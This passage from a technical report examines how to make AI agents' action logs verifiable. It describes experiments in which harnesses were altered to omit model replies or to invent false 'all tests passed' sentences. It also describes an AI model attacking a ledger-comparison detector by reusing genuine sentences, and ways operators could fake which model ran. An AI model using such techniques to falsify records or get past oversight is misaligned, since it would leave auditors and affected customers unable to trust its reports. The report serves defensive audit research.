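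None of the sixteen frameworks in the audit keeps an append-only log written by something outside the framework. Thirteen keep no append-only log at all. The other three keep one, but the framework writes it, and in one case also calculates the checksum that protects it. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last, where the first model gave none. Human annotators rechecked only that disputed verdict. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

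The researchers then gave aider, a programming harness, a hash chain and modified it to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left the model's reply out of the record. In another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain inevitably passed verification in all 28 runs, because it covered whatever the harness wrote.

The researchers found similar gaps in software that nobody had modified. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or adds an unrecognized argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing.

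SWE-agent had refused nearly all of these calls, so the gaps probably don't hide any changes to files. But they do hide what the model tried to do, which matters in a case like the blocked 400-euro refund. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader can't tell from a record alone whether it is one of the 33.

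### What a reader can tell from the record alone

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot problems by carefully reading a log that only the harness had written. They had five harnesses work on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from a standard collection of software bugs. Three AI models and a panel of human volunteers read the logs, along with two files that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the final changes to the code.

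For the tampering test, the researchers removed, rewrote or invented one passage in each of 115 records. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, given both versions side by side, could no longer reliably tell which one was altered.

| Reader | Named the fault | Noticed an altered record | Called an unaltered record altered | Share of its evidence it called corroborated | Share that was corroborated |
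|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | not measured | not measured |

The records helped the models find what had gone wrong. The models named the fault in at most 17 percent of runs when they had only the final code. The two extra files account for some of the improvement, since Claude Sonnet 5 reached 64 percent with those files and no record.

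Readers were much worse at noticing tampering. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the most alterations, but it also marked two out of five unaltered records as altered, so an auditor could hardly rely on it. The human panel raised few false alarms but missed nearly two thirds of the alterations. Claude Sonnet 5 was no better at noticing larger alterations than small ones.

The last two columns cover the passages each model quoted to support its answers. The researchers counted a passage as corroborated unless it was the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it counts tool output that the harness had saved. Even so, the models overrated their evidence by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. The researchers then predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 on the GPT-5.5 runs, and found a gap of 30.

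Omissions were especially hard to spot. When the researchers asked the models directly whether records from the modified aider were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 objected to all 14 records with an invented sentence. It objected to only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and to 5 of 13 honest records, so it could barely tell incomplete records from honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro objected to more honest records than incomplete ones. Likewise, a reader of the shop's log might question the 400 euros in entry 5 but would have no reason to suspect that a second refund was missing.

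### What an outside ledger adds

Dai and colleagues then set up a second writer, a system outside the harness's control that kept its own ledger of the same events. It recorded every request to the model, every reply, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Another program compared the ledger with the harness's record. Text that appeared only in the ledger suggested that the harness had omitted it, and text that appeared only in the harness's record suggested that the harness had invented or rewritten it.

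The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods in the modified aider runs. The most convincing test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, and the researchers fixed all the rules in advance. The program flagged 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered ones. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of those 84, but these were real gaps in SWE-agent's records. The program also flagged every record that the researchers deliberately compared with a different task's ledger, so lax rules don't explain the lack of false alarms.

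An earlier test shows why the researchers had to set the rules before seeing the records. With the exceptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model. The number fell to 1 after the researchers had seen the records and added more exceptions.

Later tests of two more harnesses under the frozen rules detected 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms. For one of these harnesses, the script the researchers had registered found only three of eight omissions. It found all eight after they corrected how it decoded that harness's files.

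The researchers also had an AI model attack the system. The model had been given the rules and tried to get one invented passage past the program in each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A one-line correction then stopped every attempt in a second round of 50, though it caused a few false alarms on one harness. In the shop's log, the equivalent attack would copy a genuine approval from one refund to another. The copy would be easy to recognize if the approval named the order and the amount.

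A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, a modified harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the false result too. The record of programs revealed the failure in all 11 runs in which a test failed, because a failed test program ends with a different status code from one that passes.

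These results come from five programming harnesses, tasks of at most seven minutes, and a single operator. None of the tasks involved payments or customers, so the detection rates may not carry over to an agent like the shop's. The method does not check prompts written by the harness itself, and it has only the status code for the last tool output of a run. It also assumes an honest operator, since whoever owns the ledger can rewrite it. The model provider's copies of the calls offer some protection against such rewriting. The researchers retrieved copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The provider returned copies of only 73 percent of the calls from the two harnesses they added later.

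### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that better ways of reading a log can't solve the problem of omissions. The proof assumes that the party under audit writes its own log and may leave out actions, but never records an action it didn't take. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them, and that the audited party can't change their records. A rule for reaching a verdict is sound if it supports only true claims and rejects only false ones.

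Take the shop's claim that in March an employee approved every refund above 100 euros before the payment company received the request. Suppose the agent's log for that month lists two such refunds, of 180 and 320 euros, and the staff system holds an approval for each. At least two histories fit these records:

- The agent sent only these two refunds, and the claim is true.
- The agent also sent a refund of 150 euros that nobody had approved, the harness left it out, and the claim is false.

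An auditor who has only the log and the approvals sees the same records in both histories. A sound rule therefore has to return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Zhao calls this the "same records" lemma. Signatures and checkpoints don't change the result, because they cover the same entries in both histories.

The payment company's records can distinguish the two histories. If they show that the agent sent a 150-euro refund, and the staff system's records are complete and contain no approval for it, the claim is false in every history that fits the evidence. One such refund is enough to disprove the claim, even if much of the other evidence is lost.

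Supporting the claim takes far more evidence. The auditor needs independent records that would show any unapproved refund. If such a refund could have happened without changing those records, no sound rule can return "supported". The auditor also needs independent evidence of the approvals. If only the harness recorded them, or if the independent record omits the amount, it remains possible that nobody approved 320 euros.

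The table applies the three verdicts to the March claim.

| Evidence | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings require approval above 100 euros | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent did |
| The log, the staff system and the payment company agree on the 180-euro refund | Undecidable until the auditor has matched every other payment |
| The payment company shows a 150-euro refund by the agent, and complete staff records contain no approval | Contradicted |
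| The payment company shows the same refund, but the staff system has lost its records for that hour | Undecidable |
| The payment company shows a 150-euro refund that is not in the log, from an account that employees also use | Undecidable, because an employee may have sent it |
| The payment company's records cover every refund, and each one above 100 euros matches an earlier approval of that amount | Supported |

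The proofs are only a few lines each, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. Zhao's model assumes that logs contain no invented entries, although Dai and colleagues easily made a harness produce them. It also requires auditors to be certain of their conclusions, whereas they normally work from samples and accept a small risk of error. By that usual standard, an auditor with incomplete records could still reasonably conclude that the shop usually follows its rule. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits.

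In Zhao's own example, different teams within one firm keep the records, which may be enough when the audit concerns the agent and the team that runs it. In the refund case, the staff system isn't independent if the audit concerns the whole shop. The shop could add a backdated approval to satisfy a regulator, or delete a real one to claim on its insurance. Once a witness held a checkpoint of the staff system's records, the shop couldn't make either change undetected.

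### Who can keep a second record

Several parties already handle parts of a refund, and each could record what it sees.

| Second writer | What its record can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The input the model received and the tool call it proposed | Whether the harness carried out that call or changed it |
| Gateway, a program that forwards tool calls | The request as it left the harness, including the amount | Calls that took another route |
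| Authorization server, which issues permissions | Who approved which amount, and when | Whether a payment followed, or what the person understood |
| Payment company | The request that arrived and the amount paid | Why the agent made the request |

Together these records could settle the dispute about the coffee machine. If the provider's copy shows that the model proposed 40 euros and the gateway forwarded 400, the fault is in the harness. If the gateway forwarded 40 and the payment company paid out 400, the fault is in the payment software. The payment company's record would be weak evidence on this last point because the company, though independent of the shop, has a stake in the outcome.

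Operators can also record an agent's activity at the level of the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) uses a monitoring feature called eBPF to observe both an agent's network traffic and its requests to the operating system. Such a monitor can catch what scripts do outside the harness's log. But it runs on the operator's machine, so it protects better against a faulty harness than against a dishonest operator.

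Who signs the record also matters. Several projects issue signed receipts for agents' actions, but *Notarized Agents* (2026) notes that in some of these projects the agent platform or a gateway on the operator's side signs them. It proposes that the receiving service sign instead, so the payment company would issue a receipt for the 250 euros and sign it with a key that the shop doesn't hold.

### Comparing the records in both directions

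To compare the shop's log with the payment company's records, an auditor would do three things:

1. Look for a log entry for every payment. The 250-euro refund has none, so the log is incomplete.
2. Look for a payment for every refund in the log. A refund without a payment may have failed, or the harness may have invented it.
3. Compare the amount, order number and time wherever both records contain the same refund. This exposes an entry of 40 euros for a payment of 400.

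Both steps are needed because the first would miss invented refunds and the second would miss the 250 euros. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of wrongdoing. For example, a refund sent just before midnight on 31 March may appear in the payment company's April books, and Shaw's test produced hundreds of recorded decisions that no client acted on.

Both records need to use the same reference number for each refund. Without one, an auditor has to match refunds by amount and date, and two refunds of 40 euros on the same afternoon are easy to confuse. If one were missing from the log, the other could appear to account for both payments.

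Numbering events can also reveal some omissions before any comparison. In the design of *HANSARD* (2026), recorders outside the agent's control number the events on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If the gateway's log contains requests 311 and 313 but not 312, a request is missing. This works only for requests that pass through the gateway and receive a number.

### When both records miss the same action

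If the shop and the payment company agree to leave out the 250-euro refund, their records match and comparing them doesn't reveal the omission. Zhao's proofs don't cover this case because they assume the independent writer is honest. The customer's card statement would still show the refund. Each additional record kept by another party makes collusion harder, since that party would also have to take part.

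An action can also be missing from both records even when no one is dishonest. The agent might compensate a customer with a store voucher, or send the money through a second payment company that the auditor doesn't know about. If the harness fails to log the action, it won't appear in the log or in the first payment company's records.

Theodoro asks whether an auditor could at least estimate how many actions are missing from every log. The method, capture-recapture, estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose the harness logged 80 changes to customer records, the gateway logged 75, and 60 appear in both. If the two logs lose entries independently, the estimated total is

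80 × 75 / 60 = 100

The logs together contain 95 different changes, so about five are missing from both.

Theodoro tested a version of this with real outages of the logging software. Besides two activity logs, the method used a record of the system's final state, which shows the effects of many actions whether or not they were logged. Its 95 percent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical problems. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 90 percent, which is too close to the study's 90 percent target to say whether the method met it. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had affected both logs.

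The estimate can also be badly wrong without warning. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the final state didn't reveal. With a fifth more loss, the interval contained the true number in only 19 percent of trials, and it was barely wider than before. An operator that hides particular refunds would cause similar losses, so the method suits accidental gaps better than deliberate ones.

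The more reliable remedy is to remove the agent's unrecorded routes. In their main GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues ran each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the recording program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The shop could similarly give its payment key only to the gateway and remove the agent's ability to issue vouchers. An auditor would have to confirm this by inspecting the shop's systems and access rights, perhaps with the help of attestation, because the logs can't show that no other route exists.

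## Can a log prove which model ran and on what input?

A signed log entry cannot by itself prove which model produced an answer. Suppose entry 4 in the shop's log also names the model, version M, and records the input and the reply, a proposed refund of 40 euros. The signature proves that someone with the shop's key signed this statement. But the shop could have run a cheaper model, or an employee could have typed the reply. If the shop's insurance covers only errors by version M, the shop has a reason to name M even if something else produced the reply.

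An honest shop may not know either, because it probably rents the model from a provider. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't check whether a routing service has secretly switched to another model to save money. Faults can have the same effect as a switch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that serve the model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool calls were only 61 to 72 percent similar to those of a reference version. The provider's own copy of a call is a useful second record of the input and output, but it doesn't prove how the output was produced.

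The log must also identify model "M" precisely. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a hash of the weights file identifies them exactly. But operators often run a quantized copy, whose weights have fewer digits so that the model runs faster. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines signed quantized files. In one pilot, honest conversions of the same model produced three different files, and the published file matched none of them. The log should therefore contain the hash of the file that ran. To trace that file back to the original model, an outsider also needs the conversion recipe, the build of the conversion software and a hash of the calibration data.

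### How a chip vouches for software

Attestation replaces the operator's word about its software with a statement signed by a chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works on protected processors from Intel and AMD:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
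2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The chip signs the measurements together with a random number from the client, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with a list of expected values.
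5. If everything matches, the client sends its data, encrypted with a key that the machine created at startup and included in the signed report.

The protected part of the machine, called an enclave, also encrypts its memory, so the company that owns the machine can't read the data.

The same mechanism could support a log. The attested program would load the weights, hash them, run the model, and sign an entry containing hashes of the weights, input and reply. If the program doesn't hash the weights, attestation shows which program ran but not which model it loaded.

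A measurement is only useful if someone knows what software it stands for. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the public source code and get the same file, and so the same hash. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in code, because Intel and AMD keep them closed. The client has to trust the manufacturer for those layers, and trust that the chip's secrets haven't leaked. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected hardware, often with physical access to the machine, which an operator normally has.

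### Apple's public list of software

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. In the design it published in June 2024, Apple enters the measurements of every software release in a public append-only log, so it can't remove a release unnoticed. Before sending a request, the device fetches the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can read it. Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, so that researchers can look for hidden functions or security flaws.

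This prevents Apple from sending one user's request to a server with special software unless it lists that software publicly. But a listed release can still contain a flaw, and researchers may find it only after the phone has sent its data. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so the user relies on one company for nearly everything that attestation is meant to check.

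The public log covers software releases, not requests. The servers are designed to delete a user's data once they have replied, which protects privacy but leaves nothing to examine in a dispute. If the shop's agent ran on such a system, the customer could learn which releases Apple had approved by Monday but not what the model received at 10:02, so the shop would still need its own log.

Google's Private AI Compute is a comparable service with attestation and a transparency log. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed it for Google, noted that the service relies on proprietary hardware and runs on Google's centralized infrastructure.

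### The AVERI and Google pilot

In the summer of 2026, Google let the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that audits AI companies, test a Google model under attestation. Such tests normally put one side at risk. If AVERI sends Google its questions, the questions may end up in the training data of a later model, and if Google hands over the weights, it may lose valuable property.

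The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. Google streamed the weights into an enclave on its own cloud service, and AVERI sent in the encrypted questions. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, ran the test only after both sides had approved the code.

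According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI did not see the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the replies. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies themselves. According to a MINT newsletter, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions to run a second test of the same model.

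The design lets each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Gemini did not fully meet this condition. Replacing its proprietary components with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved functions.

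Google remained in the chain of trust in other ways. Its services signed and verified the attestation report. It published reference values for the operating system, and outsiders validated the build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds because they require private signing keys. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, which wasn't supposed to see the questions.

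*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google cannot see the test prompts. The technical report, which Isaac and Messing co-wrote, supports only the claim that Google could not see them if its attestation services were honest and the uninspected code did not leak them. There is no sign that either condition failed, and the arrangement was still stricter than a contractual promise not to keep the prompts.

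The pilot offers less evidence of which model ran. The procedure in the technical report does not compare the tested weights with those that serve Google's customers. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes a system that would link the two. It runs the benchmark in protected hardware and lets users verify that they are interacting with a compliant model.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent, based on NVIDIA's measurements. They found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review.

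### Running the model again

Anyone who has the weights can also check entry 4 by giving the model the same input and comparing the replies. However, the same model can give different replies to the same input.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software picks one partly at random. The temperature setting controls how much chance is involved, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. If the log contains both, the checker can repeat the choices.

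The rest comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100, because each sum rounds back down. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling together. The tiny differences that result occasionally change which token scores highest, and everything after that token can change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different replies.

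Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of this variation is predictable. With the same chip type, software and number of requests in the batch, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit. The exceptions were a few quantized models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they happen to arrive. To make a run repeatable, an operator would have to log:

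- the exact weights, in the form that ran
- the type of GPU and the way the work was divided among several of them
- the versions of all the software involved
- the batch size at every step
- the full input, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the seed

Most of these rarely change. The batch size changes constantly, but it adds only one number per step.

The checker may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In tests on parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B, the program's results matched those of the real chips exactly, including all 71 million intermediate values in one attention block, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. This could make it possible to check a log years later, when the original hardware is gone. But the program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use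 only some of their weights for each token, and most leading models are this type.

Operators can instead remove the source of the variation. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released software in September 2025 whose results don't depend on the batch size, and got 1,000 identical replies in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of speed at about 61.5 percent for the basic version, while Cankaya gives about 20 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) instead has the server generate text at normal speed, then check it under fixed conditions before releasing it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips, though only for the linear layers, which do most of a model's multiplication.

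An auditor who can repeat runs exactly needs to check only a sample. If an operator has falsified a share *p* of its entries and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one log entry in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. If only one in a million is false, the chance drops to 0.3 percent. Cankaya's method is aimed at operators that misreport on a large scale. In a dispute, though, the parties already know which entry to check.

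### Accepting small differences

When the checker can't reproduce the conditions exactly, it can measure how far the logged reply departs from the one it would expect. In the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, the checker uses the operator's seed and feeds the whole logged reply through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again. At each position, token *i* gets the score

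*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's own score for the token, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the random number that the seed produces. The checker then subtracts the score of the logged token from the highest score. If the two tokens are the same, the difference is zero.

Suppose the shop changes the model's reply from 40 to 400 to blame the agent. The checker might calculate a score of 9.1 for "40" and 4.3 for "400", a gap of 4.8. If harmless rounding had caused the difference, the scores would more likely be nearly tied, such as 9.10 and 9.09.

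In the experiments, over 98 percent of honest operators' tokens exactly matched the checker's. The researchers tested whether the average gap could expose dishonest or faulty setups while falsely flagging at most 1 percent of honest ones. After about 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 at detecting weights reduced to 4 bits, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtler changes, such as lower precision in the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

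The method did worse when honest operators used different GPUs. With the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a simulated fault that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1 percent of the time. Either matching the hardware or giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this.

These figures apply to many tokens taken together. A refund request may be only a few dozen tokens long, and a compressed model will often write exactly the same request as the original. Checking entry 4 alone could therefore reveal that the amount was rewritten, but probably not that a cheaper model was used. To detect a cheaper model, the auditor would have to check many of the shop's entries.

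Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which revealed 4-bit weights after only two tokens. A valid fingerprint shows that the model processed the text but doesn't prove that the model wrote it, because an operator could write any reply itself, run the right model over that text, and record the resulting fingerprint.

All forms of re-running require the model's weights. The shop's insurer can't get them for a commercial model, so it would have to rely on the provider or on an auditor to whom the provider gives access. The provider would also have to keep retired versions for as long as disputes may arise.

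### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof lets someone check the calculation without having the weights or repeating the work. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then runs the model, records the intermediate results, and commits to those too. The proof shows that these results satisfy the equations that define the model, from the input to the reply.

The checker can test many equations quickly because random tests expose errors. For example, the most common operation in a language model is matrix multiplication. To check that *C* = *AB*, the checker can pick a random vector *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind and usually derive the random values from a hash of the proof so far, so the provider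 can't choose values that would hide an error. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

Such proofs have become much faster. In 2024, zkLLM could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves a run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Proving the run takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6 US cents. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check.

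Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, it processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU when running 24 texts at once, and its proofs take up about 19 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation.

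Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped. But they are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short.

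Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. This changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86 percent of the time, although its versions of two newer Qwen models score within 2 percentage points of the originals on standard tests. An operator must serve the whole-number version from the start, because it can't later produce a proof for a reply that came from the ordinary model. If it does so and logs the input and seed, it could save money by proving only the replies that someone disputes.

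*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to all the intermediate results and reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12. Checking one path can miss an error elsewhere, and the provider has to reveal the weights on that path.

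### What each method proves

| Method | What it proves | Who or what must be trusted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed entry | Who signed the statement | The operator | Almost nothing |
| Attestation | Which software ran and, if that software hashes them, which weights, input and reply | The chip manufacturer, the hardware's protection and whoever checked the software | Under 5% more computing, plus code review |
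| Exact re-running | The logged input and settings give exactly the logged reply | Whoever has the weights and repeats the run | One more run per checked entry, and detailed records |
| Re-running with tolerance | The replies fit the named model, within a known error rate | Whoever has the weights and repeats the run | One fast pass per checked entry; many tokens for subtle changes |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights give the reply, or a token of it, in whole-number arithmetic | The cryptography and the proof software | About 40 to 95 times the normal computing |

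All the methods below the first row can tie a reply to an input, but none can show that the input was genuine. If the shop wants to blame the agent for the 400 euros, it can reword the customer's complaint until version M proposes 400, then log that run. The attestation would be valid, the re-run would match, and the proof would verify. The shop could also leave the complaint unchanged and try different seeds until one produces 400, which is why Sable derives the seed from a number that the client supplies.

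The customer could expose the rewording with their own copy of the complaint if the log contains the full text or its hash. But the customer has no copy of the shop's instructions to the agent or of the order data the agent looked up, so the shop could still alter those. If a checkpoint reached a witness at 10:02 on Monday, the shop would have almost no time to alter them after the mistaken refund.

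## What do verifiable logs cost an operator, and how can they be used against it?

Hashing and signing log entries adds very little overhead, but making each action wait until its record is safely on disk adds more. The largest burdens are legal and commercial, because a detailed log holds personal data and business secrets, and a court can order the operator to hand it over.

### Computing and storage

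Bindschaedler and colleagues timed their prototype on 10,000 artificial events. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event, and the full system, with its hash chain, Merkle tree and signed blockchain transactions, took 47.6. The size of an event grew from 272 to 512 bytes. The full system therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's abstract gives the overhead as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the totals.

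The software built a tree and signed a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event, so about one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds. An operator could do this in the background while the agent keeps working. The researchers also replayed 38 real actions of a programming agent, and the full system added about 14 microseconds to each. A language model often takes seconds to reply, so no customer would notice the delay. A million events of 512 bytes fill about half a gigabyte, and long prompts and tool outputs would probably take up far more space than the hashes.

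Blockchain fees depend heavily on the network. The researchers project that 100,000 events, with one transaction per 100 events, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a network that bundles transactions before passing them on to Ethereum. They measured the computation each transaction used but assumed the fee rates and the currency's price, both of which fluctuate.

### When a record counts as stored

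As Shaw's crash tests showed, a log can lose entries that it hasn't yet saved to disk. The operating system usually holds new data in memory and copies it to disk a little later. If the shop's harness writes entry 5, sends the 400 euros, and loses power before the entry reaches the disk, the money has left the account but the entry is gone. The harness can prevent this by waiting for the disk to confirm the entry before it sends the refund, but this delays every refund.

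*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures how waiting for a record to be safely stored affects performance. The tested program checks a request against a policy, records the decision, and returns a signed receipt that states whether the record is safely stored. The table gives the results for four parallel workers on an Apple M4 Pro computer.

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second | After a sudden loss of power |
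|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.94 microseconds | 1.7 million | There is no record |
| Record written, no wait for the disk | 142 microseconds | 27,193 | The newest records may be missing |
| Wait until the disk confirms the data | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 | Every confirmed record survives |
| Wait for the data and all file details | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 | Every confirmed record survives |

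Waiting for the disk made the program more than a hundred times slower. Adding workers didn't help, because the program saves one record at a time to keep the records in order. Throughput stayed near 243 requests per second with one, four or eight workers, while the median delay rose from about 4 to 32 milliseconds as the workers queued.

For the shop, a delay of 16 milliseconds is trivial. An operator with thousands of actions per second would have to split its log or save several waiting records in one disk write, as many databases do. Beshane tested only one write per record. The operator could also wait for the disk write only on actions it can't undo, such as payments, and risk losing a few records of harmless actions.

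Strict recording can also stop the agent. If a disk write fails, Beshane's program refuses further requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the log. A full disk at the shop would then halt all refunds until someone fixed it. The log can still lose entries if the disk reports data as saved when it isn't, and because the program doesn't make a second copy, a fire in the server room would destroy the log.

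### Personal data in a permanent record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as when a company needs the data for a legal claim. The shop could therefore keep its eight entries while the dispute over the coffee machine continues. But if the customer asks for erasure years later, removing the name from entry 1 would change that entry's hash and break the chain.

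Storing a hash of the customer's phone number instead doesn't solve this, because someone can still recover the number by guessing, as with the refund amounts earlier. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. A program that tries a million per second can test them all in under three hours, and a modern graphics card can do it in seconds.

The remedy is again to add a long secret random value before hashing. The shop has to store that value outside the log so that it can be deleted later. It should also pick a new value for each entry, because otherwise the same phone number would always produce the same hash, and a reader could link that customer's complaints. When the customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes the phone number and the random value. The hash stays in the chain, which still verifies, but nobody can work out which number it came from.

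Longer data, such as the text of the complaint, can sit outside the chain in encrypted form. Destroying the key then makes the text unreadable, even in old backups. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive their keys in two steps:

*K*ₜ = KDF(master, *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = KDF(*K*ₜ, *i*)

KDF is a function that turns one key into others, *t* is the number of a batch of events, and *i* identifies an event in the batch. The researchers warn that deleting an event's own key, *k*ₜ,ᵢ, achieves nothing, because the operator can derive it again from the batch key *K*ₜ. By the same logic, deleting *K*ₜ isn't enough while the operator still has the master secret. Before deleting both, the operator must save the keys of all the events it wants to keep. A separate random key for each customer would be easier to destroy, though the operator would have more keys to look after.

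Destroying the key also leaves short content open to guessing in this design. The permanent record includes a hash of the unencrypted content so that an auditor can later confirm that the decrypted text is genuine. Someone could check guesses against that hash even after the key is gone, so short content needs to be hashed together with a secret random value.

Separate keys also allow selective disclosure. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can read only those events. This works as long as the operator decides what to disclose, but if a court orders the operator to hand over *K*ₜ, the recipient can read the whole batch.

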